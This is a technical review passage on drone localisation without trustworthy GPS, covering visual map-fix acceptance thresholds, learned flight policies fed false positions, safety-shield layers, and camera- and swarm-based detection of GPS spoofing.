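Suppose the prediction has a standard deviation of 5 metres and the fix has a stated standard deviation of 2 metres. A sound fix lowers the ratio to 0.14 on average, so rejecting it leaves the ratio 0.86 higher than accepting it would. A fix that is 40 metres wrong raises the ratio to about 48, so accepting it leaves the ratio 47 higher than rejecting it would. The threshold is 0.86/(47 + 0.86), or 1.8%. If the prediction's standard deviation grows to 20 metres, the same calculation gives a threshold of 25%.

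Judged by squared error, a drone that has flown for a long time without a fix should accept matches that are more doubtful, because its own position estimate has become nearly as bad as a false match. But squared error doesn't account for collisions, border crossings, or the filter's overconfidence after a false fix. Near a building or a border, the threshold for acceptable doubt should be much lower, even if the drone has drifted.

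### Risk and coverage

To choose a threshold, developers can rank matches by a confidence score and accept them from the top down. Coverage is the share of matches they accept, and risk is the share of accepted matches that are false. A risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage.

In SASGeo's synthetic trials, ten of the 220 answers were wrong, so accepting every answer gives 100% coverage and a 4.5% risk. If the confidence score ranked those ten last, rejecting only those ten would reduce the risk to zero and coverage to 95.5%. If the score were unrelated to correctness, the risk would stay near 4.5% however many answers the software rejected.

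A 1% risk on the curve is an average over all accepted matches, and the least certain of them may have a 10% chance of being wrong. Showing with 95% confidence that the average is below 1% takes about 300 independent accepted matches without an error, which is more data than SASGeo's trials provide.

The curves in *SASGeo* rank answers by how far the best candidate's score leads the others. Trukhina and Vashkelis describe this lead as uncalibrated, meaning the probability of error for a given lead is unknown, so the software can't apply the acceptance rule, which requires that probability.

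The evidence on whether such a lead is useful is mixed. Miller and colleagues measured how close the scores of the next nine candidates came to the best score:

RS = average of (sᵢ / s₁) for i = 2 to 10

A value near 1 means that many places compete with the chosen one. SASGeo combines this value with the ratio of the median score to the best score. Across nine retrieval methods and six datasets, the combination separated right from wrong matches better than older score-based measures, averaging 0.92 out of 1. That figure depends partly on how many of the matches were right.

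In contrast, *Reference-Induced Consensus for Selective Posed-Reference Visual Localization* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that the gap between the best and second-best scores barely predicted failure, scoring 0.52 to 0.55 where 0.5 is chance. The two results may be compatible, because Kang and colleagues counted a position as a failure if it was off by more than 5 centimetres in small indoor scenes or 25 centimetres in larger ones. A large gap may identify the right street without showing that the position within it is accurate.

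A lead also shows only that no other place in the searched region matches as well. If the true place is outside that region, or has changed too much to recognise, a single lookalike may lead by a wide margin.

Kang and colleagues propose a better way to score a position's accuracy. Their software computes a position from each of eight reference photographs, then combines the spread of the eight positions with an estimate of how well the tracked image points determine them. This method scored 0.82 on indoor scenes and 0.77 on city landmarks. It would probably be weaker against aliasing, since eight photographs of the same wrong street can produce positions that agree. In a metro station with bare, repetitive corridors, the software could not compute the combined score for 25% of images on one level and 53% on another, and it rejects all such images.

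A threshold tuned on one part of a route cannot guarantee the error rate on the next. In *Quantile Transfer for Reliable Operating Point Selection in Visual Place Recognition*, Rajani, Milford and Fischer (2026) set a threshold on the first tenth of each image set, where they supplied the correct matches, and transferred it to the rest by its rank among the scores instead of its absolute value. They aimed to accept no false matches and, averaged over seven retrieval methods, succeeded in 35% of segments of a drive through Oxford and 59% of segments of street images from Pittsburgh. The best earlier method succeeded in 22% and 30%. The images were taken at ground level, and a geometric check after retrieval might have removed some of the false matches.

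### Accumulated belief in the COLD experiment

A single image contains no evidence from earlier in the flight. A drone can't move a kilometre between two frames, so a match that implies such a jump is probably wrong.

Quemada-Torres, Jaenal and colleagues (2026), in *Topometric Autonomous Vehicle Localization by Combining Visual Embeddings and Feed-Forward 3D Models*, tested the value of this evidence on COLD, a set of indoor image sequences from a mobile robot. They compared two methods. Direct retrieval searches the whole map for the nine photographs most similar to the camera image, and a network computes the robot's position from them. The second method keeps 200 weighted candidate positions, which together represent the current estimate of where the robot is, and moves them according to the robot's odometry. It then takes reference photographs only from places where the candidates carry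 substantial weight.

The map came from one cloudy-day sequence and the test images from another, with the window blinds in different positions. Between frames 820 and 900, direct retrieval repeatedly jumped to a similar-looking region, while the method with accumulated belief stayed close to the true position. Both methods had run from the first image, so neither received a correct position just before the difficult stretch.

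Quemada-Torres and colleagues chose this stretch before running their own method. They looked for consecutive frames where the map contained a nearby photograph but none of the nine retrieved photographs came from the right place. The experiment therefore shows how belief can prevent a jump, but not how often jumps occur. Their results on 4Seasons, a set of outdoor driving sequences, suggest that jumps are uncommon but cause large errors. Direct retrieval had a lower median error than their method (0.14 metres compared with 0.17) but a higher mean error (1.40 metres compared with 0.27).

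The COLD robot moved on a flat floor and used odometry to update its position estimate as it moved. A drone also climbs and tilts, and its odometry often relies on the same camera as its map matcher, so repetitive ground can degrade both at once. Past estimates are therefore likely to protect a drone less than they protected the robot.

### When the history is wrong

Using estimates from earlier images helps only while those estimates are right. The method from the COLD experiment searches the whole map only when it processes the first image. If all 200 candidates later cluster around the wrong place, the software takes its reference photographs from there and never compares the camera image with those from the correct place.

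SASGeo's proposed check against odometry has a similar weakness. It favours a new position that matches the previous one plus the motion since. After a false fix, it therefore favours another false position, shifted from the first by that motion.

Trukhina and Vashkelis also intend to correct the drone's position only after several frames confirm the correction. If errors were independent, an error rate of 4.5% would produce three wrong answers in a row only 0.009% of the time. But errors over repeated houses occur in consecutive frames, so the chance that all three are wrong could remain close to 4.5%.

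Particle filters can in principle recover by adding new candidates. *Localization Is Sufficient for GPS-Denied Aerial Navigation* tested a version that draws candidates from the whole map when a distinctive image contradicts the current belief, and uses them only if the next image also supports them. This did not measurably raise the success rate with either slightly outdated or pre-disaster maps. Over uniform forest, the candidates kept gathering at wrong places that looked similar.

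The same study calculated in advance how closely each map tile resembled distant ones and gave less weight to images from ambiguous ground. This also brought no clear improvement, perhaps because an ambiguous image already spreads the candidates' weight over several places. An operator could still use the calculation before take-off to see which parts of a route have lookalikes elsewhere.

A location estimate built from successive matches becomes more reliable as the drone passes distinctive ground. When Terlizzi and Fathian matched building layouts, the ranking of the correct location fluctuated early in the flight and settled as the camera recorded more buildings. False building detections delayed the settling, but the system eventually found the right place. Software that builds its estimate this way should therefore reject more matches at the start of a search, when it has little history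 to check them against.

### Rejected fixes and drift

When the drone rejects a match, it goes back to relying on odometry, which drifts. In the car tests by Shore and colleagues, the median error was 97.0 metres with inertial sensors alone and 16.3 metres with satellite-image matches, though inertial sensors drift faster than visual odometry.

Drift can also leave the true place outside the search area, as with the NGPS window. TACO searches at most about 30 metres from the estimated position, so the matcher can find the true place again only if drift over the longest ambiguous stretch stays below that distance.

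A system can become less accurate by giving too little weight to accurate fixes, even if it rejects none. In development tests by Yin and colleagues, one uncertainty model described the errors better than a constant uncertainty did but made the updated positions worse. In some cases it gave less weight to fixes that were already accurate. Their final model reduced the error ratio described earlier by 7.7% compared with the constant uncertainty, but they did not test it in navigation.

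## A learned flight policy that receives a false position

Many learned flight policies, the networks that turn sensor data directly into flight commands, use the camera only to avoid obstacles. They work out the direction of the goal from the autopilot's position estimate, which can depend on satellite signals. If that estimate is false, the network receives the wrong direction to fly in, even though the camera still shows the obstacle ahead correctly. Researchers at Korea University showed in simulation that this can make a drone hit an obstacle in plain view of its camera.

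### One network for obstacles and goal

*GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (Jung, Hong and Yoon, 2025) describes the design that most of the recent policies of this kind share. A depth camera produces an image in which each pixel holds the distance to the nearest surface. The first layers of the network reduce this image to a list of features. The software then appends the distance and direction to the goal, and the remaining layers turn the combined list into a command.

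If *g* is the position of the goal and *p* the drone's estimated position, the two appended inputs are:

distance = |g − p|

direction = (bearing from p to g) − heading

A false satellite position makes the position estimate *p* wrong, and the same error does more harm close to the goal. If the estimate is 20 metres off to one side, the direction to the goal is wrong by about 8 degrees from 150 metres away and by 45 degrees from 20 metres away. Satellite signals reflecting off tall buildings can cause errors this large without a spoofer.

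The network needs the distance to the goal because a goal in front of a wall and a goal behind it can lie in the same direction. The depth image is identical, but the drone should fly straight on if the goal is in front of the wall and turn if it is behind. Training therefore teaches the network to give different commands for the same image, depending on the goal. When the position is false, the network may output a command that would be right at a different position.

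Jung and colleagues also argue that the goal inputs have a large influence because they join the network late, as a few numbers, while the image passes through several layers first. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much each input contributes.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) still use this design in *AirDreamer*. Their policy flew real drones at up to 1.8 metres per second. It combines a small depth image with 15 numbers, five of which describe the direction and distance of the goal.

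Some policies avoid the problem by not using a position. The policy in *End-to-End Image-Goal Navigation for Agile Quadrotors via Recurrent State Distillation* (2026) receives the current camera image, a photograph taken at the goal, and its previous command. False satellite signals can't affect it, but it could mistake a similar-looking place for the goal.

### The Korea University simulations

Jung and colleagues trained their policy by reinforcement learning in AirSim, a flight simulator with realistic images. Ten times a second, the policy received a depth image and the goal inputs, and set the drone's speed and change of heading.

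In their first test, Jung and colleagues put no limit on the false position, as if the autopilot did not check its sensors. The drone reached the goal when it received true positions, but left its normal path and collided when it received false ones. The test assumed that the attacker knew both the network's parameters and the current depth image, and they accept that this would be difficult in practice.

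They then ran the PX4 autopilot software in a second simulator, Gazebo, to measure how large an error a real autopilot would accept. PX4's innovation gate accepted the false positions throughout the test because they changed gradually, and the autopilot's position estimate moved tens of metres from the drone's true position.

In the last test, Jung and colleagues went back to AirSim and limited the false positions to what PX4 had accepted. The obstacle stood 100 metres ahead and the goal 150 metres ahead, either directly behind the obstacle or 30 metres to one side. The autopilot's check restricted the error, but the drone still hit the obstacle in both layouts.

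These are example flights, and the paper gives no collision rates. It shows that such collisions are possible, but not how often they would happen or how often the policy crashes when its position is correct. Jung and colleagues also never ran the policy and the autopilot together. For the AirSim test, they assumed that the estimate would shift as it had in Gazebo. The paper gives two values for the size of that shift, one ten times the other. The AirSim test used the smaller value, which fits the other results better. The attack also requires someone to track the drone's true position accurately from outside.

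*Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (Panda, 2026) reports results for a policy without a camera, tested in simulation. With true positions, the drone reached its goal in about 98% of flights, and the median collision rate was about 2%. With the false positions that were hardest to detect, success fell to 28–29% and the median collision rate rose to 70–72%. Tests on the filter's innovations detected these errors little better than chance, and two neural-network monitors of the flight raised an alarm in only 10–15% of flights. Simpler false positions did less harm, leaving success rates at 45–67%, and some of them set off those alarms almost every time.

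A policy with a depth camera would probably collide less often than this. Panda's software used the drone's estimated position to calculate where the obstacles were relative to the drone, so a false position displaced the obstacles as well as the goal. A depth image still shows obstacles at their true distance. The Korea University collisions show only that a depth image does not always prevent a collision.

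### A separate layer that can veto commands

In a modular design, one part of the software flies towards the goal, and another checks each command against nearby obstacles and changes any that would cause a collision. The safety shield in *NavRL* (2024), for example, works out which velocities would lead to a collision within a set time. It replaces the policy's command with a safe one only if the command is among those velocities.

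Misyats, Harms and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Safe Reactive Navigation for Multirotors Systems using Control Barrier Functions*, built such a layer into PX4. It uses live readings from a depth sensor and keeps no map. For a single obstacle at measured distance *r*, the rule amounts to a limit on the speed *v* towards it:

v ≤ k(r² − ε²) / 2r

Here ε is the closest permitted distance, 0.7 metres in their tests, and *k* is a setting, 2.5 per second. The drone may approach at up to 2.2 metres per second from 2 metres away and up to 0.6 metres per second from 1 metre away, and must stop approaching at 0.7 metres. If a command would break the limit, the layer changes the commanded acceleration as little as possible.

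This rule doesn't use the drone's position on the Earth, so a false position can't change where the rule places the obstacle. It does use the drone's speed, which Misyats and colleagues estimated from a camera and motion sensors. In a drone that also uses satellites, a false position that drifts steadily could distort the speed estimate. If the estimate were 1 metre per second too low, the layer would allow 3.2 metres per second instead of 2.2 at a distance of 2 metres.

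In one experiment, a pilot in a university hallway tried to fly the drone into obstacles. The layer steered it around or over them and stopped it in front of a wall. In another experiment, the drone followed an oval path at up to 2.75 metres per second and avoided a panel that the team placed in its way during the flight. The hallway test is relevant to false positions because the layer responds to a dangerous command in the same way whether it comes from a pilot trying to crash or a policy acting on a false position.

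Faster flight needs a sensor with a longer range. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning*, flew a learned policy with a safety filter through forest at up to 7.5 metres per second. Braking from that speed at 4 metres per second squared, the highest acceleration in the oval test, takes 7 metres, which is more than the 5 metres at which Misyats and colleagues capped their range readings.

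Obstacle avoidance can still depend on the drone's position estimate even when it runs in a separate layer. The filter in *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026) compares the drone's position with stored coordinates of the obstacles. In three indoor flights, it had to avoid nine cylinders, each 60 to 80 centimetres across, using positions from a motion-capture system. If the position came from satellites instead, an error of a metre or two could make the filter block safe commands and allow dangerous ones.

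Even a layer that senses obstacles directly can't correct the route. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) points out that a safety filter has no model of the task and depends on the main controller for progress. A drone with a false position would avoid buildings but still fly to the wrong place. Obstacle avoidance would not have kept the stray drones out of Estonia, because a border is not a physical obstacle.

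The layer can also stop the drone. *NavRL++* (2026) reports that a shield may find no safe velocity in dense clutter and command the robot to stop, and it makes the shield optional for this reason. Misyats and colleagues add that their layer has no information about obstacles outside the sensor's view and is sensitive to false range readings.

No one appears to have published a test of a learned policy with a separate obstacle layer under false satellite positions. The speed rule and the hallway experiment give good reason to expect that the layer would reduce collisions, but they don't show by how much.

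### Training with missing or false inputs

Developers can also expose a policy to faults during training. *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments* (Wisniewski, Chatzithanos and colleagues, 2024) did this with a simulated ground robot that had to find a goal in a 10 m by 10 m maze. In some zones the camera image went black, or the laser range readings became very noisy. The policies that used the laser also received the robot's distance and direction to the goal, which were always accurate. The study therefore tested bad perception with a true position, the opposite of the Korea University case.

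Training with blackouts made the camera policies more successful when blackouts occurred. The best of them used DreamerV3, which AirDreamer builds on. Training with blackouts raised the share of runs in which it reached the goal from 73.2% to 80.6% with small blackout zones, but lowered it from 90.8% to 86.4% in mazes without blackouts.

The extra successes came partly from taking more risks. In one test with large zones of laser noise, a policy trained without noise reached the goal in 26 of 100 runs, crashed in 24 and ran out of time in 50. The same type of policy trained with noise reached the goal in 49 runs and crashed in 51. In a maze without obstacles, a camera policy trained with blackouts drove in circles inside the dark zone and often found the goal that way, which would be dangerous if there were obstacles.

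The scoring explains this behaviour. The robot gained 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 for a collision, but it also lost 1 in total if it ran out of time. Stopping was therefore as costly as crashing. Suppose a collision cost *C* points instead, and the robot had a probability *p* of reaching the goal if it kept moving and otherwise crashed. Ignoring the small cost of each step, moving is better than stopping when

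p − (1 − p)C > −1

which gives

p > (C − 1) / (C + 1)

When *C* is 1, the threshold is zero, so the robot should move however small its chance of success. When *C* is 9, it should move only if the chance is above 80%. A heavier penalty for collisions would probably make a policy stop more readily when its sensors fail, but the policy would also complete fewer missions.

More recent studies train policies on false positions. Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance*, simulated delivery drones that fly fixed routes, broadcast their positions and avoid one another by changing speed. In a random share of one-second steps, the training program replaced the true traffic data with harmful false data containing position errors of up to 60 metres. The resulting policy kept near-collisions, in which two drones come within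 100 metres of each other, close to zero until about 35% of the steps were false. An ordinary policy did so only up to about 25%. When 95% of the steps were false, the policy trained on false data had about 5 near-collisions per simulated episode and the ordinary one about 18.

However, the errors in one step were independent of those in the next. If 35% of steps are false, the chance that ten given consecutive steps are all false is about 1 in 36,000. A real spoofer, by contrast, can transmit continuously for minutes. Zongo and colleagues expect the benefit to shrink as the errors become more persistent.

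Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025), in *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*, tested persistent errors. They trained a policy in stages with increasingly harmful inputs, then gave it kinds of false position that were absent from its training. When the error was constant, the policy completed 99–100% of simulated missions, compared with 20–24% for the best of the other methods designed to resist false inputs. A policy with no training against false inputs did better than those other methods, though much worse than the staged one, which suggests that training for the wrong kind of error can be worse than not training for errors at all.

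This policy had no camera either, so the result may not apply to policies that combine images with a position. With training, a policy can learn to stay farther from obstacles or to stop when its inputs look strange, but it cannot work out its true position if all its information about position is false.

### How far the simulations carry over

Policies trained in simulation can fly real aircraft. *Quadrotor Navigation using Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2025) describes one that uses depth images and the drone's estimated state. Without further training, it flew outdoors under trees at up to 3.8 metres per second, and also at night, although it had difficulty backtracking in mazes. AirDreamer needed no tuning for real drones either. A real drone runs the same network as the simulated one, so it depends on the goal inputs in the same way. The Korea University finding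 that a false position can steer a policy into a visible obstacle is therefore likely to hold for real aircraft.

The collision rates are much less likely to carry over. They could be lower in practice, because the receiver might detect the false signals first and an attacker would know the drone's true position only roughly. They could also be higher, because real depth images have gaps and noise that make obstacles less distinct, and a false position can disturb the velocity estimate that the flight controller uses. The AirSim test did not include this last effect.

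A better test would run the policy and the autopilot together in one simulator for several hundred flights, with and without a separate obstacle layer, and count the collisions and the flights that end in a standstill. The researchers could then repeat some of the flights with a real drone inside a net, changing the reported position in software to avoid transmitting a false signal.

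## Using a camera to detect false satellite positions

A drone without a camera cannot always detect a false satellite position, however good its software is. Khazraei, Meng and Pajic proved in *Black-box Stealthy GPS Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2024) that false GPS data can move a drone arbitrarily far from its route while its measurements look almost exactly like those of a normal flight. A camera can expose such attacks, and Sharifi and colleagues list visual odometry among the defences that can cross-check GPS in real time. How much the camera helps depends on whether it measures motion or position, and on whether its errors are independent of the satellite receiver's.

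### False positions that no detector can find

The theorem concerns a quadcopter with two sensors. GPS measures its position, typically five times a second, and an inertial measurement unit (IMU) measures its orientation and rotation rates. An attacker adds to the GPS position an error that grows at a constant velocity *C*. The autopilot treats the error as a departure from the route and corrects for it, so the reported position stays on the route while the drone moves away from it.

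The proof compares this flight with one in which nobody interferes. The false measurements are the same as those from a normal flight that began with a velocity wrong by *C*. In a stable system, the effect of a wrong starting velocity dies out. The theorem requires that two copies of the system with the same inputs but different starting states, *x* and *x′*, converge exponentially:

‖x(t) − x′(t)‖ ≤ κ ‖x(0) − x′(0)‖ λ⁻ᵗ

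Here κ and λ are constants greater than 1. After a short time, the false measurements match the normal ones, while the drone keeps moving away from its route by *C* every second. Better control does not solve this, because an autopilot that quickly corrects disturbances also removes the traces of the false data.

Here, "no detector" means that, for any test, the probability of an alarm under attack exceeds the probability of an alarm in normal flight by at most ε. Khazraei and colleagues prove this limit, which shrinks towards zero as *C* does. A slower error takes longer to cause harm, but ε does not grow with the length of the flight, so collecting more data does not help detect the attack.

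They also simulated a flight around a square with 100-metre sides, in which the drone finished 10 metres from its intended endpoint. Over 5,000 runs, two standard detectors raised alarms about as often under attack as in normal flight. Slow deviations have also worked on real vehicles. RNL (2026), a radionavigation laboratory at the University of Texas, reports subtly steering a superyacht a mile off course.

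Some slow errors may still be detectable in practice, despite the theorem. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (Park and Yoo, 2026) tested a monitor that analyses the differences between measurements and predictions in ArduPilot's filter, known as innovations. In simulation, the monitor detected errors growing at 2 to 20 centimetres per second in all 20 runs at each speed. At half a centimetre per second, it detected one in ten. It also raised a false alarm in one of ten normal flights, but ten flights are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate well.

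One of the proof's three further assumptions is that the forces on the drone do not depend on its position or velocity. Air resistance does depend on velocity, but a slow extra motion changes the drone's tilt about as much as a light breeze does, so the change would be hard to notice.

The detector also receives only the GPS position and the IMU data, so it lacks the evidence a receiver can get by examining the radio signals. *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* (2025), for example, describes a test of how signal strength changes as the antenna turns. Signals from genuine satellites change by different amounts because the satellites are spread across the sky, while spoofed signals change too uniformly.

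Finally, the theorem assumes that the drone has no other measurement of position, but an absolute visual fix provides one. The difference between the GPS position and the visual fix includes the whole false offset, so it eventually exceeds any fixed threshold. The drone can also use the visual fix for its position after the alarm.

### Relative and absolute checks

Visual-inertial odometry (VIO) provides a weaker check because it measures motion rather than position. It can expose a growing GPS error only if that error grows faster than VIO's own error. In the simulated flight around the square, the final GPS error was about 2.5% of the distance flown, so odometry with 1% drift might have revealed it. But if the drone had flown at 10 metres per second with the GPS error still growing at 5 centimetres per second, the error would have been only 0.5% of the distance and would have looked like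 drift.

To compare the two kinds of check, let the alarm sound when

|z_GPS − z_cam| / √(R_GPS + R_cam) > 5

where each *z* is a position and each *R* its variance. Suppose GPS has a standard deviation of 2 metres, a map fix has one of 3 metres, and odometry has one equal to 1% of the distance flown. The smallest offsets that set off the alarm, ignoring noise, are then:

| Distance since the last trusted position | Check against odometry | Check against a map fix |
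|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 51 m | 18 m |
| 10 km | 500 m | 18 m |
| 50 km | 2,500 m | 18 m |

After 10 kilometres, the odometry's uncertainty is about 100 metres, and a smaller offset looks like ordinary drift.

Odometry is much better at detecting sudden jumps. It drifts by only about 1 metre over the last 100 metres of flight, so comparing it with the change in GPS position over that distance can reveal a jump of about 15 metres, however long the flight has lasted. Davidovich, Nassi and Elovici (2022), in *VISAS*, compared successive video frames with their GPS positions, first in a simulator and then with a DJI drone. They could detect false positions 1 to 4 metres from the true one over a town, at a height of 50 to 100 metres and a speed of 4 kilometres per hour. A faster drone covers more ground between checks, so the smallest detectable offset would probably be larger.

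The 18-metre limit for map fixes also depends on how accurate the fixes are. With satellite maps like those in AnyVisLoc, a realistic limit would be considerably higher. Even with good fixes, offsets below the limit go undetected. Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026), in *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, note that most defences for single drones ignore offsets of up to 10 metres because they resemble normal GPS error, and that such defences are often enough to keep a single drone safe.

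*DeepSIM* (Xue, Niu and colleagues, 2020), an early absolute check, used a trained network to compare the drone's camera image with a stored satellite image of the place that GPS reported. Its dataset, described in the *DeepSim* code release, has 967 aerial photographs with matching satellite images. This kind of check can show that the drone is probably not where GPS reports, but it can't determine where the drone is. It is also likely to miss small offsets, because satellite images of two places 20 metres apart show mostly the same ground.

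### A shift common to every drone in a swarm

Drones in a swarm can check one another without a camera. They measure the distances between them by radio and compare these with the distances between their GPS positions. If one drone has a false position, the distances disagree. But if every drone's position is wrong by the same offset *b*, the offset cancels:

(xᵢ + b) − (xⱼ + b) = xᵢ − xⱼ

No test that uses only these differences can detect the shift. In an August 2026 study, Park and Yoo reproduced a published cooperative detector and tested it against a slowly growing common shift. The detector flagged one of 60 simulated attacks, or 1.7%, which is below the 5% false-alarm rate they set.

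VIO has the same weakness over time, because an offset that was already present at the start also cancels.

Park and Yoo restored detection by giving half the drones an absolute reference, a position source that does not depend on satellites. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the detection score rose to 1.0 for shifts growing at 5 or 20 centimetres per second, and to 0.73 at 2 centimetres per second. In another simulation, eight drones running ArduPilot drifted about 10 metres without setting off any of ArduPilot's built-in alarms. Four of them had an absolute reference, and the software used the measured distances to locate the other four with a median error of 0.39 metres.

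Park and Yoo also derived how slow a shift can be before the reference's own drift hides it. Let the shift grow at speed *v* from time *tₛ* until the flight ends at time *T*, and let the reference drift at up to speed γ. To avoid false alarms, the threshold must be at least γT. If the reference drifts in the same direction as the shift, the disagreement at the end is only v(T − tₛ) − γT. This exceeds the threshold when

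v > 2γ / (1 − tₛ/T)

In the tests, the shift began a quarter of the way through the flight, for which the formula gives a limit of 2.67γ. The measured limit was 2.66γ plus 1.3 centimetres per second, and noise probably caused the added constant. For a drone flying at 10 metres per second with 1% odometry drift, γ is 10 centimetres per second and the formula gives a limit of 27 centimetres per second. A map fix does not accumulate drift, so the limit depends mainly on the fix's noise.

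Most of these tests used artificial position references. The version with a simulated camera relied on coloured landmarks at known positions, and its accuracy fell sharply once the drones had drifted more than about 4 metres and the landmarks began to leave the view. The study therefore strongly supports using an absolute reference, but gives little evidence of how well a map matcher would provide one over real ground.

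In practice, spoofing does not shift every drone's position by exactly the same amount. Park and Yoo (2026) point out in a follow-up paper, *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax*, that spoofing transmitters are much closer than satellites, so each drone receives the false signals from a slightly different angle. This changes the measured distances by 20 to 40 centimetres across a swarm 90 metres wide. In simulation, 16 drones detected these differences in 13–60% of ten-second windows during straight flight and, with precise receivers, in every window during a formation turn. A swarm may therefore be able to detect the attack without cameras, but it would still need an absolute reference to find its true position.

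### Detection rates in experiments

*Securing the Control and Navigation Surfaces*, an undated research poster by Saldiran, Cetin and Inalhan, reports "robust spoofing detection" from a visual-inertial system that uses AI, but gives no rates for missed attacks or false alarms.

In *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation*, Aldeen, Irfan and colleagues (2026) used vision-language models, neural networks that take both images and text, to detect false satellite positions in road vehicles. Each model receives up to twelve images from four seconds of driving and a sentence describing the changes in speed, acceleration and turning rate. It then classifies the vehicle as going straight, turning left, turning right or standing still. The system raises an alarm if the satellite positions imply a different manoeuvre.

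The team trained two models on driving in Tokyo and tested them on recordings from Tuscaloosa, Alabama. Both identified the manoeuvre correctly in 95% of cases. Without the images, accuracy was 82% and 86%. To simulate spoofing, the team edited the recorded coordinates, so the experiment involved no false radio signals:

| False satellite data | Test cases | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Turn in the wrong direction | 10 turns | 10 by both models |
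| Movement while the vehicle stood still | 20 windows | 20 by both models |
| Fixed position while the vehicle moved | 60 windows | 56 and 53 |

These samples are small. Detecting ten out of ten is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true detection rate as low as 74%. The four-second windows also overlap, so they provide less evidence than the same number of separate events. Aldeen and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for normal driving.

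The camera's contribution to spoofing detection is also uncertain. Without a camera, a turning-rate sensor can distinguish a left turn from a right one, and a wheel-speed sensor can show that a vehicle is moving when its satellite position is fixed. For the two motion attacks, the system calls the vision-language model only after the satellite and wheel speeds disagree. A camera might add more on a drone, which has no wheel speed. But the method would not help against the slow errors in the theorem, because a gradual sideways shift does not change the apparent manoeuvre. Aldeen and colleagues exclude such attacks from their main scope.

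For comparison, a team at East Texas A&M University tested AI spoofing detection without a camera, using a public set of 96 real drone flights, 42 normal and 54 under controlled spoofing (Harrison, 2026, *Researchers test AI to detect GPS spoofing in drones*). Some spoofed flights had one fixed false location, and others had false coordinates that changed over time. The team set aside 22 whole flights for testing so that a model could not score well by recognising a flight it had partly seen in training.

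The eight models in the study used motion data but no GPS data. They can probably detect spoofing because the autopilot responds to a false position by changing how the drone flies. Chronos, a model pretrained on other time series, performed best and needed only ten consecutive readings. It scored 97.5% on a measure that combines the share of abnormal sequences detected with the share of alarms that were correct.

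This is a good result on real flights, and it is consistent with the theorem. If a false position changes slowly enough, the drone's motion readings are almost the same as in normal flight, and a detector that uses only those readings will miss it. The score therefore applies only to the kinds of spoofing in the dataset.

The score also does not measure the false-alarm rate in ordinary use. Suppose half the test sequences were abnormal, the model detected 97.5% of them, and 97.5% of its alarms were correct. It would raise a false alarm on 2.5% of normal sequences, or 90 times an hour at one check a second. If only one sequence in a thousand were abnormal in practice, about 96% of alarms would be false. Requiring several alarms in a row would reduce the number of false alarms, but by less than if the errors were independent.

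A comparison with a simple rule, such as a limit on sudden changes in speed, would also be useful. *When Foundation Models Are One-Liners* reports that Chronos and similar models did no better than simple methods at detecting anomalies from prediction errors. The Texas team instead trained a separate classifier on Chronos's output, so that finding may not apply to their study.

Neither study shows how well a camera and map would detect real spoofing of a drone. The closest test with real spoofing signals used a different source of absolute position. *GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Opportunistic Position Information* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2025) compared satellite positions on Android phones with positions from Wi-Fi and mobile networks, using motion sensors to smooth the estimates. The data included attacks at Jammertest 2024, an event for testing receivers against interference. At a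 low false-alarm rate, the method detected up to three times as many attacks as the methods it was compared with.

### When the camera and GPS disagree

An alarm shows that two positions disagree, but not which one is wrong. Suppose GPS and a map fix are 200 metres apart. Let *s* be the probability that GPS is badly wrong and *f* the probability that the map fix is, both before the comparison. If the errors are independent and equally likely to produce such a gap, the probability that GPS is the wrong one is

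s(1 − f) / [s(1 − f) + f(1 − s)]

If the chance of a false map fix, *f*, is one in a thousand, the right response to a disagreement between the camera and GPS depends on the chance that GPS is being spoofed, *s*. In a region with almost no spoofing, *s* might be one in 100,000, and the map fix is wrong in about 99% of disagreements. Near an active spoofer, *s* might be one in ten, and GPS is wrong in about 99% of them. The system should therefore trust GPS in the first region and the camera in the second. A fixed rule to trust the camera would often replace a good GPS position with a false match on ordinary flights.

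Odometry can sometimes show which of the two positions is wrong. If they agreed 500 metres ago and are now 200 metres apart, odometry that drifts by 1% of the distance travelled is off by only 5 metres and can easily identify the false one. Slow spoofing is harder to detect this way. A GPS error growing at 5 centimetres per second takes six minutes to reach the 18-metre alarm limit. At 10 metres per second, the drone covers 3.6 kilometres in that time and its odometry drifts by about 36 metres, twice the disagreement between the two positions.

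How the camera and GPS positions diverge over time can also help show which one is wrong. If the camera system mistakes one place for a similar-looking one, its position usually jumps, while the spoofed GPS positions that are hardest to detect drift gradually. This evidence is not conclusive, because GPS positions can also jump, and a slowly changing error in the camera's assumed tilt can make the camera's position drift.

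More sources help if most of them are right. When a quarter of the absolute references in the swarm simulations were false, Park and Yoo still recovered positions to within 0.31 metres. When half were false, the error rose to 2.27 metres because the correct references were no longer a majority. A drone with one GPS position and one map fix has the same problem whenever one of them is wrong. Park and Yoo distinguished an attack from a reference fault in all 40 test cases by adding a different kind of sensor. A second downward-facing camera would probably help less, since it would image the same misleading ground.

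If no other evidence shows whether the camera position or the satellite position is correct, keeping both is safer than averaging them. It is then also safer to choose an action that is acceptable at either position, such as moving away from a border near both.

### Common causes of error

Agreement between a camera and GPS is strong evidence only if their errors are independent. Suppose one map fix in a thousand is false, and a false fix is equally likely to fall anywhere in a search area of one square kilometre. The chance that it falls within 18 metres of a given spoofed position is about one in a thousand, so a false fix would confirm a spoofed position about once in a million fixes. If even 1% of false fixes had the same cause as the false GPS position and agreed with it, the rate would be about ten times higher.

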